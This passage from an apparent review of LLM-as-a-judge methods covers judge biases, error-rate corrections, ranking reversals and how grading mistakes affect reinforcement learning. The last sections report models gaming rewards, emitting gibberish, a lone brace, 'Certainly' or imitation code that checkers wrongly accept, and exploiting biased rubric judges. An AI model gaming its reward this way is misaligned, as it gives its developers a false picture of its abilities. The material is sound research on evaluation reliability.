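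A reader would choose this order, which is nearly the reverse of the order by F1. Luigi's loses no points because the annotator looks for errors, not differences from a reference.

However, small penalties can add up to more than a large one. Suppose one translation of a restaurant's website says it closes at six when it opens at six, and also has a misplaced comma. Its penalty is 5.1. Another translation is accurate but has four slightly awkward phrases, for a penalty of 4. A stricter annotator finds six awkward phrases in it, so its penalty rises to 6 and it scores worse than the inaccurate translation. Some of those six marks may only reflect the annotator's preferences. Separate totals for accuracy and style would show that only the first translation has a serious mistake.

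Counting only errors also favours answers that say little. "Somewhere vegetarian" contains no false statement, so it is penalised only if the annotator treats the missing recommendation as an error. Long answers have more room for mistakes, so evaluators need to compare answers of similar length or divide the error count by length.

*Rubric-as-Experts* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used small Qwen models as judges to mark translation errors using MQM's categories. The models found more errors when the prompt described more types, but they also raised more false alarms. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a program to decide whether a translation needs checking and to select up to three relevant categories.

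This improved the results, but false alarms remained. On Chinese–English, the better version marked close to 70% of the words that people had marked and had an F1 of 33.8%, which implies a precision of about 22%. So people hadn't marked nearly four in five of the words it marked, though some of these may have been real errors that people missed.

### Length, order and the judge's own style

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists three common biases in judges. They may favour longer answers, the answer in a particular position, or their own output.

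Position bias is the easiest to deal with. The evaluator can present each pair in both orders, as Shi and colleagues did, and count the pair as a tie if the verdict changes with the order.

A judge's preference for long answers is a problem because people don't always share it. Lyu and colleagues sampled long and short answers equally and found that always choosing the longer one would have matched people's choices only 43% of the time, and always choosing the shorter one 53%. For open questions, the figures were 33% and 62%. The bias also varies by judge. One of the three judges in RECOM gave slightly higher relevance scores to longer answers (a correlation of about 0.19), while the other two did not. RefEval's instruction to discourage extra material works against the bias, but could overcorrect when the reference is short.

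A judge's bias towards its own output is harder to prove, because that output may be better. All the judges in Lyu and colleagues' study strongly preferred model-written answers to human-written ones, but that alone doesn't show that the judges were wrong. Studies where people also graded the answers, such as MORQA, provide stronger evidence.

A reference may reduce this bias when it settles the answer. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found little sign that judges favoured their own answers on factual questions when they had a reference. In MORQA, GPT-4o scored its own answers above the experts' even with expert references. A reference can settle which facts are right, but the judge still has to decide how much detail and what style are appropriate in a long answer.

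Using a judge from a different developer removes the most direct form of self-preference, but not a general bias toward prose that sounds like a language model, so the judge should also grade the human reference. If it rates the reference far below answers that people consider worse, its other scores are suspect too.

### Training with a reference-guided judge

Shi and colleagues also used RefEval to train models. DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 instructions at a cost of about $40. Two small models first learned to imitate these references. Each model then wrote five answers to every instruction and judged all ten possible pairs itself. Finally, direct preference optimization (DPO) raised the probability of the best answer relative to the worst.

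The table shows the results on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. Higher scores are better.

| Training | Llama 3 8B: AlpacaEval / Arena-Hard | Qwen 2.5 7B: AlpacaEval / Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 / 42.2 | 48.8 / 56.5 |
| Then DPO, with ROUGE choosing the answers | 56.4 / 52.1 | 50.9 / 67.4 |
| Then DPO, judging without references | 67.5 / 53.8 | 65.1 / 71.8 |
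| Then DPO, judging with RefEval | 73.1 / 58.7 | 70.0 / 74.1 |

Most of the improvement over imitation came from letting the models judge their own answers, and references added another 2 to 6 points. ROUGE was a much weaker guide on AlpacaEval. References helped a good deal with coding and mathematics. They also helped Llama considerably on creative tasks, but helped Qwen less. This fits the idea that a reference is most useful when part of the answer is definite.

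Language models judged the answers on both benchmarks, so preferences that language models share could account for some of the gain. A model that learns to favor answers resembling DeepSeek's may score well with GPT-4 for the same reasons that GPT-4o rated its own medical answers above the doctors'. AlpacaEval corrects for length but not for other features of style, and Shi and colleagues didn't have people compare the trained models' answers.

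## What grading mistakes do to scores, rankings and training

Every grading method makes some mistakes, and their effect on a score depends partly on how good the graded model is. Let $a$ be the model's true accuracy, meaning the share of its answers that are acceptable. The *false-negative rate* $f_n$ is the share of acceptable answers that the grader marks wrong. The *false-positive rate* $f_p$ is the share of unacceptable answers that it marks right. The measured accuracy is then

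$$s = a(1-f_n) + (1-a)f_p$$

The first term covers the acceptable answers that the grader accepts, and the second covers the unacceptable ones that it also accepts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. The table applies the formula to three models graded by that judge.

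| True accuracy | From right answers | From wrong answers | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 21% | 48% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 81% | 3% | 84% |

The weak model gains 18 points and the strong one loses 6. The middle score is correct only because the two kinds of mistake happen to cancel. A model that never gave a right answer would still score 30%, and a perfect one would score 90%.

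### Correcting the score

An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true accuracy:

$$a = \frac{s-f_p}{1-f_n-f_p}$$

For the weak model, this gives (0.48 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.30, which is the correct value. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

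Statisticians call the denominator Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts wrong answers as often as right ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge can have high overall accuracy but a low $J$. A judge that accepts every answer has high accuracy when most answers are right, but its $J$ is 0, so no correction can recover the true score.

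To estimate the two rates, people grade a sample of answers by hand and the evaluator compares their verdicts with the judge's. Suppose the sample has $N_r$ right and $N_w$ wrong answers, and the judge grades $N$ other answers. The variance of the corrected score is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{s(1-s)}{N} + (1-a)^2\,\frac{f_p(1-f_p)}{N_w} + a^2\,\frac{f_n(1-f_n)}{N_r}\right]$$

Automatic grading is cheap, so $N$ can be very large, but increasing $N$ shrinks only the first term. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers in the hand-graded sample, the weak model's corrected score of 30% has a margin of error of about 11 points, even if the judge grades a million answers. Having people grade 200 random answers, without using the judge, would give a margin of about 6 points.

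So this correction is worth using only with a good judge. Lee and colleagues' analysis implies that, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are right, two equal error rates must both be below about 15% for the corrected score to beat hand-grading alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on the easier AlpacaEval data.

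The correction also depends on what the hand-graders count as right. If they reject "Try Luigi's" because the reference names an Indian restaurant, the judge's rejection of Luigi's doesn't count as a mistake, and the corrected score is as unfair as the original.

### How a better system can score lower

Suppose a grader never accepts a wrong answer, but rejects some right ones.

| | System X | System Y |
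|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| Right answers marked wrong | 5% | 15% |
| Measured accuracy | 76% | 72.25% |

Y is the better system, but it scores almost four points lower than X. It would have scored higher than X if the grader had rejected less than 10.6% of its right answers. Dividing each score by the share of right answers that the grader accepted (0.95 for X, 0.85 for Y) gives the true scores. Correcting both scores with the average error rate of 10% still ranks X first, with 84.4% to Y's 80.3%.

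If the error rates are the same for both systems, the order is safe. The false-positive terms cancel in the difference, leaving

$$s_Y - s_X = J\,(a_Y - a_X)$$

Grading mistakes multiply the gap by $J$, which shrinks it but keeps its sign as long as $J$ is positive. Lee and colleagues' example judge has a $J$ of 0.6, so a five-point lead becomes a three-point lead. Detecting the smaller lead takes roughly $1/J^2$ times as many answers, or nearly three times as many here.

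Grading error rates that depend on an answer's style, length or content can reverse the ranking of systems. Matching against a single reference is an extreme case. In the earlier example where people give four acceptable answers, the false-negative rate is 60% for a system that always says A and 90% for one that always says D. A system that says D could therefore score far below one that favors A but often makes mistakes.

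Changing the grader can also change a ranking. In Kamalloo and colleagues' study, a different system came first when people did the grading. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* reports that many models rose by 200 places or more after the company replaced a faulty mathematics checker on its public leaderboard.

### A reversal in biology

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without the final letter and had to decide, without a reference, whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. In each cell, the first figure is for Gemma and the second for Qwen.

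| Subject | True accuracy | Judge's score | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 73.8% / 73.5% | 77.6% / 82.2% | 89% / 95% | 49% / 43% |
| Biology | 76.6% / 71.8% | 69.9% / 82.6% | 75% / 99% | 65% / 61% |
| Law | 33.4% / 30.8% | 72.3% / 69.8% | 86% / 84% | 72% / 66% |

In biology, Gemma's accuracy was nearly five points higher than Qwen's, but its score from the judge was almost 13 points lower, mainly because the judge rejected a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and hardly any of Qwen's. Some of those rejections may have been reasonable, since Fiedler counted any answer with the right final letter as correct, even when the reasoning was poor.

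In the law results, the judge more than doubled both models' scores, and it got the gap between them almost exactly right only by luck. $J$ was below 0.2 for each model, so if the judge's error rates had been the same for both, the gap would have shrunk to less than half a point.

Fiedler then tried to correct the biology scores. Applying Qwen's error rates to both models made the comparison much worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind. Using each model's own error rates gave a difference close to zero, but the 95% interval ran from −64 to +53 points because $J$ for Gemma was only 0.09.

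A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the model's accuracy on the hand-graded sample and adjusts it according to how the judge's scores differ between that sample and the full test. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse, which limits the error a poor judge can introduce. PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 5. Fiedler recommends measuring a judge's error rates separately for each model, and making weaker claims when $J$ is low or differs between models.

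Error rates can also vary with how similar a model is to the judge. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The researchers also used one model as the judge, grading other models against its answers, so a right answer was marked wrong whenever the judge had the question wrong. Weaker models scored too high, especially those from the same developer as the judge, and stronger models scored too low.

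### Rankings on open-ended prompts

Lee and colleagues measured how much this matters for ordinary conversation, using data from Chatbot Arena, where the "right" answer is the one users preferred. They ranked six models by the judge's raw scores and by the corrected scores on 100 random splits of the data. The table shows how often each method reproduced the full human ranking.

| Judge | Hand-graded share of the data | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
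|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

The correction helped a great deal with the first two judges. GPT-4.1's raw scores already ranked the models well, so correcting them with a small hand-graded sample mostly added noise. The correction did help with a larger sample.

Rankings also depend on which judge the evaluator picks and can change with the arrangement of the judge's prompt. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) checked 15 pairs of models in which one was expected to beat the other on open-ended benchmarks. The main judge reproduced 12 of the 15 expected results, but only 8 held with every judge. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that a cosmetic choice of ordering in the judge's prompt changed the top-ranked answer for 15% to 41% of prompts. A lead that disappears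 with a new judge or a reordered prompt is weak evidence that one model is better, though neither result shows which ranking was correct.

### How mistakes weaken a training signal

Developers also use graders to train models. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a grader gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

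Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of mistakes in such rewards. The same $J$ appears here. A right answer earns an average reward of $1-f_n$ and a wrong one earns $f_p$, so the advantage of being right is

$$(1-f_n) - f_p = J$$

Subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward removes whatever reward right and wrong answers share, leaving a signal scaled by $J$. (Some training methods also divide by the standard deviation, which adds another factor.) If the checker's mistakes are random, a positive $J$ should slow learning but keep it going in the right direction. At $J=0$ there is no signal to learn from, and a negative $J$ rewards wrong answers more than right ones.

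In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, which makes $J$ 0.2. The model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% after training with clean rewards. With half the rewards reversed, it learned nothing.

But even when mistakes are random, $J$ doesn't fully explain their effect on training. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4. In another study, on programming, false positives did slightly more harm than false negatives at the same $J$.

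### Right answers that earn no reward

Most training on mathematics uses rule-based checkers, which apply fixed rules to the final answer. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that one such checker had marked wrong. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were right. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 and found only one that was wrong. The most common causes of the checker's mistakes were ordinary words in the answer or the reference, formatting, and differences in notation, such as writing a range as an interval instead of an inequality.

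The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not the false-negative rate. The model wrote four answers to each of about 250,000 problems, roughly a million in total. If the checker accepted nearly all the other answers and they were right, the false-negative rate was about 10%.

Even so, such mistakes can waste a lot of training. If the checker rejects all eight answers to a problem, none scores above average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Early in training, the rule-based checker found no right answer for about 50% of the problems, compared with 35% for the language-model checkers.

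Xu and colleagues trained a small model, TinyV, to recheck only the answers that the rule-based checker rejects. This added about 6% to training time and raised Qwen 2.5 7B's average score on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from one benchmark, where the score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. They had built that benchmark from answers that are hard to check. Scores on the other three changed by about a point in either direction. Xu and colleagues graded those three with the rule-based checker, so it may have missed some of the improvement.

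### Checkers that a model learns to fool

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found a similar weakness in three rule-based checkers. On average, the checkers accepted 86% of right answers to mathematics problems. On general science questions, the share fell below 60%. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right.

Language-model checkers recognized more of the right answers, raising the share from 84% to 92% on the hardest of the four mathematics datasets. Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen 2.5 7B with three kinds of reward.

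| Checker used in training | Average score on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Rules alone | 55.0% |
| Rules, with an ordinary small model rechecking rejections | 57.3% |
| Rules, with a specially trained version of that model | 55.6% |

The specially trained checker was more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but training with it gave a worse result. After about 450 rounds, its rewards rose sharply, while GPT-4o's grades for the same answers later fell steeply. The model had learned to produce a single opening brace or a long stretch of gibberish, either of which the checker would accept.

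The ordinary checker had a similar weakness. In a separate test, it accepted meaningless symbols 24% of the time, compared with 30% for the trained checker. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model being trained wasn't strong enough to discover this weakness. A checker that gave only a verdict, without first writing out its reasoning, was much harder to fool.

### When consistent mistakes delay, stall or ruin training

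A model can learn something from a grader's mistakes only if they are consistent. To see what models learn from such mistakes, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on sums with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They could calculate every answer exactly, so they could add a chosen mistake to a perfect checker and still measure the models' true accuracy.

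| What the checker gets wrong | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Rejects right answers in a common mathematical format | delay |
| Rejects right answers written in English | longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right number | stalls |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | stalls |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | collapses |

Consistent false negatives mostly slowed training, because the model could learn to avoid them and still answer correctly. When the checker rejected English, Qwen switched to Chinese. The other model, OLMo, added repeated English words that confused the language detector. A checker that rejected every answer on some topic would be worse, since the model could never learn that topic.

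Consistent false positives did more damage because the model learned to trigger them. Once nearly every answer earned a reward, being right no longer affected the reward. The two trigger words had different effects because the model wrote different kinds of answers with them. Answers with "Certainly" still contained normal arithmetic, and OLMo's accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under the perfect checker. Answers with "python" contained imitation code followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

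The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict the outcome. Egashira and colleagues' checker made fewer mistakes at first when it accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number than when it accepted them on both sides. But training went worse, probably because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low. $J$ can't predict this either, since it is calculated from the same two rates.

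Using the perfect checker for one in ten training steps was enough to delay progress rather than stall it, but preventing the collapse required using it for half the steps.

### What this means for open-ended answers

The evidence on training comes mostly from mathematics. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. They found a smaller set of studies in which judges score open-ended answers with rubrics. These judges also tend to accept too much. Measured against the verdicts of a panel of leading models, one weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3% of medical rubric items and wrongly rejected 6.8%. On science rubrics, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%.

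Models can learn to exploit these judges too. During training with the weak medical judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%. Training with a strong judge showed no such trend, but other judges that didn't use the rubric still preferred the answers from before training on 78% of prompts. Apparently the strong judge applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric rewarded the wrong things. In a different experiment, researchers deliberately gave each judge one of eight biases, and models learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps.

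None of these experiments tested what happens when the checker rejects acceptable answers because they differ from one person's choice. The arithmetic suggests that the model would lose variety. In the example with four acceptable answers, A matches the reference most often, so training would push the model towards always answering A. Its answers would all remain acceptable, so a measure of accuracy wouldn't show the lost variety. Adding a few more references wouldn't remove this pressure, since common answers would still earn a reward more often than rare ones.
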